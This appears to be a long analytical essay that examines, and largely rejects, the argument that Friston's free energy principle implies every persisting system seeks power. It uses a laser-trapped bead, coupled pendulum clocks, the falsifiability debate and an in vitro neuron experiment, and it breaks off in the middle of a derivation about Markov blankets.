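# Does the free energy principle imply that all persisting systems seek power?

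## The principle, the meanings of power, and the argument that links them

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of things that persist. A persisting system, such as a cell or an animal, stays distinguishable from its surroundings and keeps returning to a limited set of states. The central idea is that we can describe any such system as minimising a single quantity, its free energy, and so as inferring what lies outside it. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and has since extended it to things in general.

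If every persisting thing minimises free energy over its future, perhaps every persisting thing seeks power, since staying in existence seems to take some control over what happens next. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals. The free energy claim would go well beyond it, because it would apply to everything that persists, not only to agents with goals.

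### From a theory of the brain to a theory of things

In the 1990s Friston worked in London, next door to a research unit directed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had helped turn Bayesian inference (working out the probable causes of an observation) into an optimisation problem. One starts with a guess about the causes and adjusts it until a quantity borrowed from statistical physics, the variational free energy, is as low as possible. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, Friston (2012) recalls talking with Hinton in his office for an hour, then writing to him with some thoughts on how a biological system might minimise free energy. Hinton never replied, and the notes appeared in print about four years later, in 2005, as the free energy principle.

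At that stage the principle was about the brain. On this view, a brain has a model of how the world produces its sensations, and it both revises its beliefs to fit the sensations and moves the body so that the sensations fit the beliefs. The idea was extended because of an argument about survival, which held that the sensory states of a system that failed to minimise free energy would disperse without limit, so the system could not exist. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy. His proof, which he called heuristic, assumes only two properties. The system must have a boundary of a certain statistical kind, and it must be ergodic, which means that the long-run share of time it spends in a state equals the chance of finding it there at a random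 moment.

Six years later, in the long monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempted what he jokingly called a theory of every "thing". He recovered quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as descriptions of inert things, whose insides one can ignore, and kept the language of inference for autonomous things, whose internal states affect what they do.

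The current version is more modest in tone. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) describe what things must do if they exist, whereas theories in biology often describe what things must do in order to exist. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't help anyone throw a ball but can be used to simulate the ball's path. They write that the principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. Testable claims come from committing to a particular model of a particular system. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, which applies the principle to product design, calls it a "descriptive equivalence", meaning that it restates ordinary physical dynamics in the vocabulary of inference.

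The range of things the principle covers has changed. In 2013 Friston ruled out a candle flame, because the flux of gas molecules destroys any boundary almost at once. The candle flame reappears in 2022 as an example of a disorderly system, contrasted with an orderly one (a concierge), just after a statement that the account up to that point applies to both kinds. Anyone arguing from "everything that persists" therefore has to say which range they mean.

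### Surprisal, boundaries and free energy

The mathematics starts from a system whose state changes through a regular flow plus random jolts. In many such systems, the probability of finding the system in each state eventually stops changing. This unchanging distribution is called the steady-state density. The surprisal of a state is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a state that a system occupies nine-tenths of the time has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and one it occupies a hundredth of the time has 4.61. Surprisal is different from the feeling of surprise. It depends on the system, since a body temperature of 41 °C is ordinary for a hen but very improbable for a healthy human. Averaged over a long time, surprisal equals entropy, a measure of how widely the system's states spread.

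Describing a thing also requires a way to separate it from the rest of the world, and the Markov blanket provides one. It is the set of boundary variables that, once known, make a system's inside and outside statistically independent. Friston and colleagues divide these variables into two kinds. Sensory variables carry influence inwards and are not directly affected by the inside, while active variables carry influence outwards and are not directly affected by the outside. In their model of a single cell, the surface of the membrane is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

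Surprisal is hard to compute, since it requires a sum over every possible cause of an observation. Variational free energy gets round this. It is an upper bound on the surprisal of present observations, computed from a model of their causes. Write *s* for the hidden state of the world, *o* for the observation, and *q(s)* for the system's current belief. Then

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is the surprisal. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the current belief is from the correct posterior, the belief Bayes' rule would give after the observation. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprisal.

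Suppose an animal notices that it is shivering, and its surroundings are either warm or cold. Before the observation, its model assigns a probability of 0.8 to warm and 0.2 to cold, and the chance of shivering is 0.1 in the warm and 0.7 in the cold. The total probability of shivering is therefore (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22, and the surprisal is −ln 0.22 = 1.51 nats. If the animal keeps its old belief, the divergence is 0.40 and F is 1.91. If it revises its belief correctly, to 0.36 for warm (0.08 divided by 0.22) and 0.64 for cold, the divergence falls to 0 and F falls to 1.51.

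This formula contains the posterior that the animal is trying to find, but it can be rearranged to need only the joint probabilities. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) shows that F is also the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o) under the current belief. For the unrevised belief, that gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.14), which is again 1.91. The animal can therefore lower F step by step without knowing the surprisal.

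The animal can't bring F below 1.51 by changing its beliefs. It has to change what it observes, for example by moving into the sun until it stops shivering. Under its model, not shivering has a probability of 0.78 and so a surprisal of 0.25. Perception can only bring free energy down to the surprisal, whereas action can lower the surprisal itself. Active inference models both as ways of reducing free energy. For actions whose results are still in the future, it adds a second quantity, expected free energy, which scores a plan by how far its predicted outcomes depart from preferred ones and by how much uncertainty it leaves.

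In the general theory, unlike in the example of the shivering animal, Friston and colleagues stipulate that the most likely internal state encodes the correct posterior, so the divergence is zero by construction and free energy equals surprisal. They note that ordinary variational inference works by shrinking the divergence, which contributes nothing in their physics. They ask whether talk of inference is then only "teleological window-dressing", and answer that the most likely paths of such systems match those of a standard statistical filter.

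The name "free energy" can also mislead. In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy is E − TS, energy minus temperature times entropy, and it measures how much work one can extract from a system at constant temperature and volume. Variational free energy is also an energy minus an entropy, which Gottwald and Braun explain is the main reason for the shared name. But its "energy" is an average of negative log probabilities, and its entropy is the uncertainty of a belief about the outside world. An animal that minimises variational free energy is therefore not thereby accumulating usable energy, and an argument that confused the two quantities would conclude that it acquires resources without having shown this. If anything, the name suggests the opposite, because hoarding fuel *raises* an animal's thermodynamic free energy.

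### What "power" and "seek" can mean

Three notions of power matter for the argument, and they come apart in simple cases.

The simplest meaning of power is the causal influence a thing actually has on what happens around it. A boulder rolling through a village has a lot of power in this sense, even though it has no goals and makes no choices.

Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. An agent with four actions has two bits of empowerment if they reliably lead to four distinguishable observations, and none if they all lead to the same one. The boulder has none because it has no actions to choose between. A guard who could open a floodgate but never does still has empowerment, because it depends on what the available actions would do. The value of the outcomes doesn't affect it, so a prisoner who can choose among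 a thousand television channels has about ten bits of empowerment over the next minute.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues devised a measure called POWER for states in a formal model of choice. A state's POWER is the normalised value that an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions, which are rules that score states as better or worse. A crossroads usually has more POWER than a dead end, because an agent there can reach more of the things it might want. Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on rewards and assumes an agent that pursues them perfectly.

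Neither formal measure is quite what people mean by power in politics. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, connect active inference with power in that everyday sense, as leverage over future states. They argue that people who attract attention and process information well gain a wider range of possible policies, which in turn helps them attract more attention and process information better. This argument depends on there being other people to attract, as there are in human societies, so it gives no reason to expect the same feedback in a bacterium, let alone in everything with a boundary.

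"Seek" is also ambiguous. It can mean pursuing something on purpose or just tending to end up there. Friston has a childhood memory that illustrates the second sense. When he was eight, he turned over an old log and watched the woodlice underneath move into the dark. He decided that they weren't looking for darkness on purpose, but were moving faster, in any direction, when the sun warmed them. Animals that move quickly in the sun and slowly in the shade will collect in the shade.

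Someone who draws the curtains to sleep seeks the dark in another sense, because they choose the action for the darkness it brings. This difference is testable. If the curtains stopped blocking the light, the sleeper would try something else, whereas the woodlice would keep running when warm even if it didn't lead them to the dark. Similarly, a weed that spreads across a field tends to gain ground, whereas an official may choose a dull post because it brings power.

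The claim that "persisting systems seek power" has six readings, because there are three notions of power and two of seeking. The mildest is that persisting systems tend to exert more and more influence on their surroundings. The most alarming is that they choose actions for the options those actions open up.

### The argument in five steps

The inference from persistence to power runs as follows.

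1. What persists keeps to few of the states it could be in.
2. One can describe this as minimising surprisal.
3. Systems that act minimise surprisal with regard to the future as well as the present.
4. Doing so for long requires control over what happens.
5. So persisting systems seek power.

Step 1 is close to a definition. According to *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, to live is to revisit some characteristic states over time. *A tale of two densities* contrasts a lightning bolt, which destroys the difference in charge that produced it, with an organism, which holds its organisation together when the environment disturbs it. Organisms grow, age and die, so their probabilities hold steady only over some stretch of their lives, and the step therefore needs a timescale. The processes that Friston had in mind in the 2013 proof last from seconds to hours. To justify the word "few", the step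 also needs an extra premise, that the system is orderly as well as steady. A steady-state density can be narrow or very wide, and Friston and colleagues say that nothing in their basic derivation makes the entropy small.

Step 2 requires the system to have a Markov blanket and a steady state. It rests on the result that such a system drifts, on average, towards its more probable states, which is exact for a trapped particle. But surprisal depends on the density the system actually settles into, so whatever the system habitually does counts as unsurprising. A moth that spends its nights circling a lamp has low surprisal near the lamp, but it need not calculate anything or steer away from an alternative. If the later steps treat minimising surprisal as the *reason* a system behaves as it does, they need a further premise about the mechanism inside it.

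Step 3 already excludes some persisting things, such as stones, which last without acting. For things that do act, the free energy in the shivering animal example is not enough, because it concerns only the present observation. To account for planning, Friston and colleagues turn to what they call precise particles, whose own states undergo almost no random fluctuations. They derive that the most likely course of action for these particles is the one with the least expected free energy, so the particles look as if they plan. They associate precise particles with living things because large systems average out their noise. They also allow that kinds of particles may differ partly in how far ahead their models reach. Step 3 therefore requires low noise and a model with some depth in time, and anyone who wants the conclusion to cover *all* persisting systems has to show that all of them have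 both.

Step 4 depends more on the world than on the mathematics. It holds if the surroundings would eventually push the system out of its characteristic states and only the system's own actions can prevent this. Hardness, shelter, dormancy or luck might prevent it instead. The amount of control needed also matters. A thermostat can keep a room within two degrees for twenty years by controlling one boiler, and controlling a second would not help. The 2013 paper describes this limited kind of control, in which active states appear to maintain the system's structure within bounds. Step 4 leads to step 5 only if the system needs growing control, or control over many things at once, and that requires an environment in which a fixed set of responses eventually fails.

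Step 5 has to move from *having* control to *seeking* it. If everything that has lasted a million years had considerable control over its surroundings, selection could explain that even if no survivor had ever pursued power, because the things without control would have disappeared. The step also requires "power" to keep the same meaning throughout. If step 4 establishes influence exerted on a few vital variables, a conclusion about empowerment or POWER needs a separate argument connecting it to that influence.

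Such an argument might start from a special case of expected free energy that Friston and colleagues describe. When they remove both the prior preferences (the outcomes that the model has the agent expecting, and so acting to bring about) and the uncertainty about observations, the remainder favours plans that leave the course of external events as open as possible. They describe this as keeping options open, which sounds much like seeking power. But this tendency appears only without the preferences, which keep an animal in the states it can survive in. An animal that must stay near 37 °C has reason to close off many futures. This argument would support step 5 only if the tendency to keep options open remained when the preferences were restored.

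## A particle in a trap, which persists without acting

The simplest system for testing the argument is a microscopic plastic bead in water, held in place by a focused laser beam. Water molecules knock the bead about at random, and the light pulls it back towards the centre of the beam. The bead stays distinguishable from the water and keeps returning to the same small region, so it counts as a persisting system as long as the laser stays on.

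### The bead and its surprisal

Let x be the bead's position along one line, with zero at the centre of the beam. The standard model of its motion is

dx = −ax dt + √(2D) dW

The first term, the drift, pulls the bead back in proportion to its displacement, and the coefficient a sets the strength of the pull. The second term represents the jolts from the water. At each instant, dW is a new random number, as likely to be positive as negative, and D sets the size of the jolts.

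Without the pull, the bead would wander off and its likely positions would spread out for ever. With it, the probability density p(x) settles down, and one can find its shape by tracking the flow of probability past a point. The drift contributes −ax p(x) to this flow. The jolts contribute −D dp/dx, because random motion carries more probability out of a crowded region than into it. In the steady state the two cancel, since otherwise probability would pile up somewhere:

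−ax p(x) − D dp/dx = 0

Dividing by p(x) gives d(ln p)/dx = −ax/D, and integrating gives a bell curve:

p(x) = √(a/2πD) exp(−ax²/2D)

The curve peaks at the centre of the trap and has variance D/a. The surprisal, −ln p(x), is therefore ax²/(2D) plus a constant, and its slope is ax/D. Multiplying the slope by −D gives the drift, −ax.

If a = 1 and D = 0.5, the variance is 0.5, and the bead spends about two-thirds of its time within 0.71 of the centre. At x = 2, the slope of the surprisal is 2/0.5 = 4, and −0.5 × 4 gives a drift of −2, as the original equation requires. The match is exact for any strength of pull and any size of jolt. For a bead in water at a fixed temperature, the surprisal is the energy stored in the trap, in units of thermal energy, plus a constant. Saying that the bead descends its surprisal therefore only restates that the trap pulls it back towards the centre, as a spring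 would.

Even "minimises" needs some care, because the jolts raise the surprisal on average. At x = 2 the surprisal falls at an average rate of 7 nats per unit of time, but at the centre, where it is lowest, it rises at an average rate of 1. Over a long run the rises and falls cancel, and the average surprisal stays at 1.07 nats.

The bead has no actions, so its empowerment is zero. Its POWER is the same everywhere in the trap (if the reward functions favour no position in advance), because an agent that can't choose does no better in one place than in another. The bead has some causal influence, since it jostles the water, but that influence doesn't grow on average in a steady state. If the density over states doesn't change, neither does the average of any quantity that depends only on the state. That would include any score of a system's influence based on the joint state of the system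 and its surroundings. A system might gain influence on its way to a steady state, or while the steady state slowly shifts, but being in a steady state gives it no tendency to do so.

The bead also owes its persistence to its surroundings. *First principles in the life sciences* (Colombo and Wright, 2018) retells Friston's thought experiment about a snowflake with wings. An ordinary snowflake falls until it melts, whereas the winged one can fly to where the air is cold enough, and so keeps its shape by acting. The wings look like the beginnings of power, but a snowflake in a freezer doesn't need them, and the bead is in the same position. The fourth step of the argument therefore fails, because a system can last a long time without having control.

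### Which particles could seek anything

If the bead counts as persisting, it alone refutes the claim that everything that persists seeks power.

Defenders can answer that the bead isn't the kind of thing the principle describes. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "particle" for something with internal states behind a boundary, where the most likely path of those states encodes a probability distribution over what happens outside. If a single number gives the bead's whole state, the bead has no internal states, so it doesn't meet the definition, whether or not it seeks power.

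They might add that the bead is at equilibrium, whereas living things use energy to stay away from it. This objection is easier to answer. In the general equation that Friston and colleagues use, a system's flow has one part that lowers surprisal and another that circulates along its contour lines without changing it. The bead cannot circulate along a single line, but in two dimensions, stirring the water can keep it circling the beam. The bead is then out of equilibrium, but its position has the same bell-shaped probability density as before, and it still has no actions.

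This version of the theory drops the assumption of a steady state and works with the probabilities of whole paths, but this doesn't help either, because the bead also has a most likely path. It is the path the bead would take if every jolt were zero. From x = 2, the bead would slide to x = 0.74 after one unit of time and then continue towards the centre.

Friston and colleagues sort particles by how their parts influence one another and by how noisy they are.

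| Kind of particle | Defining feature | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | Has internal states but no active ones | The inside has no effect on the outside |
| Active | Has active states | The inside can affect the outside |
| Conservative | Active, with almost no noise in its own states | Looks as if it minimises expected free energy |
| Strange | Conservative, and its actions reach its inside only through its senses or surroundings | Looks as if it infers and plans its own actions |

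A particle with noisy states is "dissipative", and one whose actions affect its inside directly is "ordinary".

Friston and colleagues say that the inside of an inert particle may or may not minimise free energy, and that we will never know. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They allow claims about what a thing is or knows only for active particles, which they think lets the theory avoid panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. An inert particle can't seek power in either sense of "seek", because nothing inside it affects the world.

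Conservative particles are those section one called precise. Friston and colleagues compare the simplest behaviour of these particles to that of a thermostat or a noise-cancelling circuit, which counteracts disturbances. Such particles seek in the sense that woodlice seek the dark. Only strange particles look as though they plan. Their actions are hidden from their internal states, which therefore have to treat those actions as another unseen cause of what the particle senses. An observer sees a fish hunting for food, but on this account the fish believes that the water happens to carry it along in a way that brings food to its mouth.

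However, the definition of "strange" includes some very simple systems. A household thermostat with little enough noise would seem to qualify, because its switch affects its thermometer only by warming the room. Friston and colleagues grant thermostats a weak sort of sentience, and allow that sentient behaviour can be so elementary as to be trivial. A thermostat differs from a curious animal mainly in how far into the future its model extends, and they are "deliberately vague" about that.

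The theory defines internal states as private, so Friston and colleagues hold that nobody can settle whether a description in terms of beliefs fits them. This is why the phrase "looks as if" recurs constantly, and Friston extends it to human beings in *The Physics of 'As If'*. An experimenter can still test a strange particle, just as failing curtains would test the sleeper. But the result would be a fact about that one particle, and nobody could have deduced it from the particle's boundary alone.

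The classification therefore keeps the bead from being a counterexample to the principle by narrowing "everything that persists" to things that act, with little noise and some foresight. Perhaps all of those things seek power, but if so, it is mainly because they act and have foresight. Their persistence would explain very little, since the bead persists just as fully.

### A charge the defenders half accept

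Critics have long complained that the principle is trivial and that no observation could count against it. Friston concedes much of this. He writes that the principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. In 2012 he and two colleagues told critics that "The tautology here is deliberate" (quoted in Colombo and Wright), and compared it to the circularity in natural selection, where animals are here because they are fit, and are fit because they are here. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) describes the mechanics it builds on the principle as formalising a truism, that on average systems do what they do on average.

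The bead example shows why no observation threatens the theorem. Suppose an experimenter records the bead's positions for an hour, works out the density, and finds that at x = 2 the bead drifts at −3 instead of the −2 that the density implies. The experimenter would conclude that the jolts are stronger in some places than others, that the laser moved, or that an hour was too short. If the bead is found most often around two spots instead of one, its surprisal has two valleys. Millidge (2020), in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle*, makes a similar point about the principle of least action in physics, which derives motion from a function called the Lagrangian. For any law of motion, one can presumably find some Lagrangian that fits.

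The philosopher Mel Andrews agrees with the critics that the free energy principle is empty, but doesn't consider this a flaw. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) separates a model's structure from its construal, the interpretation that connects it to something in the world. For example, Alfred Lotka wrote down a pair of equations for chemical concentrations in 1910, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing boats away. The equations themselves are about neither chemicals nor fish. Andrews argues that the free energy principle is likewise only a structure, so demanding that it be falsifiable is a category error. Only models that add a construal can be right or wrong about anything. As evidence, Andrews notes that researchers have used the principle to support both dualist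 and materialist theories of mind, as well as theories that confine the mind to the brain and theories that extend it beyond. If the principle fits all of these, it can hardly be enough to settle whether all persisting systems seek power.

Colombo and Wright disagree with that diagnosis. They hold that the principle must be something that can be true, since it is the conclusion of an argument, which they reconstruct in six steps. The conclusion is that any system that minimises free energy will keep its vital variables within bounds. The argument about power needs the converse, that any system that persists minimises free energy, which Friston does assert in other formulations. Several of the six steps are stipulations, including one that equates staying within those bounds with limiting the average surprisal of what the system senses. Colombo and Wright doubt that one can define success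 in life so easily, and borrow an example from two other critics, Gershman and Daw, in which a wolf comes upon a sudden glut of deer. If surprising states are bad for an animal by definition, the wolf should eat only as much as it is used to, and it would be making a mistake if it gorged, or if it drove off its rivals and kept the deer for itself.

Andrews faults Colombo and Wright for assuming, without enough argument, that the probabilities in the theory are more than a modeller's tools. This dispute matters little for the question of power. If Andrews is right, the principle has no content from which to infer anything. Even if Colombo and Wright are right, part of its content comes from definitions, which can't cause a wolf to do anything.

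Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, is more dismissive. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology" that people are entitled never to think about, because anything that follows from it also follows from its premises. Byrnes grants that some tautologies are worth having, such as Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in the laws of physics. Physicists who tried to avoid that theorem would keep running into it. He considers other theorems pointless trivia, and he has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without the free energy principle. A commenter objected that the same complaints would justify dismissing Hamiltonian mechanics, which applies to atoms and stars alike. Byrnes replied that people run into Hamiltonian mechanics, like Noether's theorem,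 whenever they try to solve practical problems.

Whether the principle is useful is partly a matter of taste, but Byrnes also offers an objective test of claims about what it implies. A claim that the principle implies that organisms do X is wrong if there is a very simple thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity that doesn't do X. Byrnes applies this test to learning. A simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have no use for a model of its surroundings, yet the principle would still cover it.

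The same organism can serve as a counterexample for power if it absorbs food through its skin from a broth that never runs out or changes temperature, and repairs any tears in its skin. It has homeostasis and bodily integrity, which the bead may lack, but it has no use for control over anything beyond its skin.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that principles help in building theories of particular systems, which experimenters can then test, and that generality is an advantage for thinking about AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. But it concedes that the free energy principle is not in itself a theory of agency. Active inference is such a theory, but it further assumes that the system has preferences about the future and that something sets it to act on them. The reply cites a passage in the path-integral paper that moves from the free energy principle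 to active inference, and finds the move unconvincing. That move is step three of the argument from persistence to power, the step from the present to the future. A defender of the principle with no interest in refuting claims about power therefore rejects the derivation on which those claims depend.

Ramstead and colleagues answer a different objection, that people who describe a thing as inferring mistake a feature of the scientist's model for a feature of the thing. If the laser beam moves slowly from side to side, the bead follows, so its average position is a fair estimate of where the beam is. Ramstead and colleagues call this inference in a "very trivial sense", because anything coupled to something else estimates it. They argue that making a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map does not confuse map with territory. *A framework for the use of generative modelling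 in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds the practical defence that keeping track of how a model depends on the thing it models makes coupled systems easier to analyse.

This seems a fair answer to the accusation, but it makes "inference" a very thin notion, and "preference" too. The bead prefers the centre of the beam in the way that, as Andrews puts it, "a ball likes to roll downhill". Byrnes contrasts a supercomputer that forecasts the weather with a thermostat, which "predicts" a steady temperature only in that the heater makes the prediction come true. Even if everything that persists has preferences of the thermostat's kind, it doesn't follow that anything has a motive to gather power.

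The dispute has changed little since. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still identifies the principle's generality as the core criticism of it. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns that surprisal can equal an optimised free energy "without a physical system performing Bayesian inference", and leaves the wider debate open. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) caution that the principles of physics are hard to apply in biology. One reason, given by Colombo and Wright, is that a steady-state density requires a list of possible states fixed in advance. For the bead, that list is the points on a line, but evolution keeps producing kinds of state that nobody could have listed.

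Ramstead, one of the principle's most active defenders, now sounds less confident. According to the abstract of his September talk, the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), the principle in some respects "has yet to live up to the hype", and may be too good to be true or "too true to be good".

### A test on living neurons

If the principle gets its content from models of particular systems, such a model should be testable. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) set out to test one in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They acknowledge that some people consider the principle irrefutable because it can describe any data, and propose testing instead whether it can predict what a given system will do.

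They grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes in its floor and waited about ten days for the cells to form a network. Then they stimulated the cells with patterns of 32 electrical inputs, each on or off. Two hidden sources, which switched on and off independently and at random, generated the patterns. Each of the first 16 inputs copied source one with a probability of 75% and source two with a probability of 25%, and for the other 16 these probabilities were reversed. So when only source one was on, about 12 of the first 16 inputs and 4 of the others would be on. The cells never received the sources separately, so their task resembled picking out one of two voices at a noisy party.

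With training, some neurons came to respond to one source and some to the other. Drugs that raised or lowered the network's excitability disrupted this, which fits the hypothesis that a neuron's firing threshold encodes a prior belief about how often a source is on. For the main test, Isomura and colleagues fitted a simple one-layer network model to the responses at the start of training, worked out what cost function its activity reduces, and rewrote that function as a variational free energy. Descent on this free energy gave a rule for how the connections should change, which they used to predict the later course of learning and the responses after it from the early data alone. They report that the predictions were accurate and that the changes in the connections reduced free energy. A later review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this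 the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational inference.

The forecast's success is real evidence, since the neurons could have learned along some other path. The description of the neurons as Bayesian is weaker evidence, because the same group had already shown that any network of this class can be described that way if its activity and connections reduce the same cost function. If the forecast had failed, Isomura and colleagues would have had to give up the one-layer model or the learning rule, but the theorem about drift and surprisal would have been unaffected.

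The experiment also gives no evidence about power, because the neurons had no control over the sources, which switched at random. The reply to Byrnes cites another experiment, DishBrain, in which Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulation of the arcade game Pong and found apparent learning within five minutes. Those neurons did act, but the experimenters had chosen the game and its feedback, and learning to return a ball is much narrower than seeking control in general.

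### What the argument has to add

None of this makes the principle worthless, because a theorem, such as Pythagoras's, needn't be falsifiable. Some critics think the derivation contains errors for systems more complicated than the bead, and others have called the theorems about power-seeking agents trivial too, but the argument here assumes that the mathematics is sound.

A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, so it can't by itself explain a difference between two such cases. The bead descends its surprisal and doesn't seek power. If an ambitious general also descends a surprisal, then the general must seek power because of some difference between them. Similarly, Noether's theorem doesn't show that a molecule's angular momentum is conserved until we add that the laws of physics are the same in every direction and that nothing is striking the molecule.

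To conclude that a particular system seeks power, in the sense of choosing actions for the control they bring, someone would have to establish several further things about it. All of them are ordinary empirical claims, which could turn out to be false:

- The system has the boundary and the dynamics that the theorem assumes, over the period in question.
- It acts, and its own actions keep it in its characteristic states. The bead fails here, because the laser does this for it.
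- Something inside it compares actions by their expected results. An ordinary thermostat fails here.
- Its preferences are ones that more control would serve. The mathematics doesn't fix what a system prefers.
- Its surroundings are such that its present degree of control will eventually prove too little, and more is within its reach at a cost worth paying. The organism in the unchanging broth fails here, however cleverly it plans.

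## Two coupled clocks and the disputed mathematics of Markov blankets

Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can show what it would mean for one part of a system to represent another, which a single bead can't do because it has no inside. In 1665 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two such clocks settled into the same rhythm, swinging in opposite directions, and returned to it after he disturbed them. Each pendulum tugs slightly on the beam as it swings, and the beam passes the tug on to the other pendulum.

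### How one clock infers the other

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) uses the clocks as a very simple case of active inference. If we pick one clock as the system, its swing gives the internal states and the other clock's swing gives the external states. The beam is the Markov blanket between them. Its position is the active state, and its velocity is the sensory state.

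Kirchhoff and colleagues describe this as inference for two reasons. The clocks affect each other only through the beam, so they would never synchronise if someone held it still. Once they have synchronised, each clock carries information about the other. Suppose an observer notes only whether each pendulum is to the left or right of centre. If the clocks run independently, the observer learns nothing about the second from seeing the first. If they are on opposite sides 95% of the time, seeing the first reduces the uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the clocks share 0.71 bits of information. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that the clocks are "effectively obliged to actively infer each other", which in practice means that someone who knew one clock's state could work out the other's.

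The clocks share 0.71 bits of information but have no empowerment, because neither has alternative actions. The shared information is also the same in both directions, so neither clock has an advantage over the other.

Even the labels "sensory" and "active" fit loosely, and Kirchhoff and colleagues admit to using them in an extremely broad sense. Both pendulums push the beam and so directly change its velocity, but a system's internal states are not supposed to affect its sensory states directly. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, people have made similar claims about steam-engine governors and even pebbles.

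### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues don't want to call every pair of coupled objects autonomous, so they describe the clocks as engaged in "mere" active inference. In *adaptive* active inference, a system models what its possible actions would lead to, compares them, and takes the one with the least expected free energy.

Their example is an animal on a riverbank that can't swim. It can't wait for sensory evidence of drowning, so its model has to include the results of a step it hasn't taken. Without prior beliefs about water, the animal might even be drawn to jump in, since that would resolve its uncertainty about what would happen. As animals drown, natural selection leaves those with the prior belief that "creatures like me are not found in water", and they stay away from the river.

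Kirchhoff and colleagues also imagine clocks that can jump from beam to beam. Adaptive clocks would look for a beam whose tiny movements revealed another clock, then stay there and synchronise with it. In their view, the "ultimate endgame" of adaptive inference is to become a Huygens pendulum, in a world so predictable that there is no doubt about what to do. They cite the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable place. They suggest that humans haven't reached this state, probably because other people are so hard to predict.

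The sea squirt is a difficult case for the argument about power, because it gives up most of its ability to act and this counts as success under the theory.

The difference between mere and adaptive inference has since become more a matter of degree. Kirchhoff and colleagues already held that a system weighs possible actions better when its model reaches further into the future. Friston and colleagues later used a scale of foresight to separate thermostats from curious animals. The clocks have no foresight on this scale because they respond only to the present.

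The argument about power needs a system of a higher grade than the animal on the riverbank. Avoiding a fall takes a model that looks one step ahead, but power is usually a means, so acquiring it takes effort now and brings a benefit only after a further action. Suppose food lies behind a locked door and the key is in the opposite direction. An animal that looks one step ahead has no reason to fetch the key, because there is no food beside the key. It has a reason only if its model covers fetching the key, opening the door and eating. To seek power on purpose, then, a system has to look at least as far ahead as the moment when the power becomes useful. A squirrel may bury nuts without such a model, if selection favoured ancestors that buried them. Foresight alone isn't enough to make a system seek power, because a model that looks far ahead could equally guide an animal to a quiet rock.

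### Two meanings of a boundary

All this assumes that a system with a Markov blanket looks as if it infers what lies outside. Friston tried to prove this in 2013. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divided the proof into six steps and found that three do not follow.

They first noticed that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. One is that the inside and the outside never act on each other directly. The other is that the inside and the outside are statistically independent given the boundary's present state, and neither condition implies the other.

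Holding the clocks' shared beam still stops the pendulums from affecting each other, which shows that all the influence between them passes through it. But when the pendulums swing in opposite directions, their pulls nearly cancel and the beam hardly moves. An observer who sees only a motionless beam can't tell where the second pendulum is, but could tell by looking at the first. The beam is therefore a boundary for influence but not for statistics, although Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the pendulums' motions are independent given the beam's motion.

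Biehl and colleagues give an example with four variables, one each for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. Each returns to zero on its own, random jolts disturb all of them, and the inside and outside have no direct link. Calculating from their numbers shows that the inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the senses and actions are known.

### A counterexample with four variables

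One could answer by requiring both kinds of boundary, but the main counterexample has both. Call the outside *y*, the sensory variable *s*, the active variable *a* and the inside *m*. All four return to zero at the same rate and receive equal, independent jolts. The only link is that the action pushes the outside:

drift of y = −y + a/2

drift of a = −a

The active variable on its own behaves like the bead, so its drift is minus the slope of its surprisal. The outside takes time to respond to the action. Given the present value of *a*, the outside state follows a bell curve centred on a/4 with a variance of 17/16.

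According to the original theorem, there is some belief about *y*, depending only on the internal state *m*, for which the drift of *a* is also minus the slope of the free energy. If the belief has an average of b, the divergence term in the free energy has a slope of (a − 4b)/17 with respect to *a*. The theorem therefore requires

−a = −a − (a − 4b)/17

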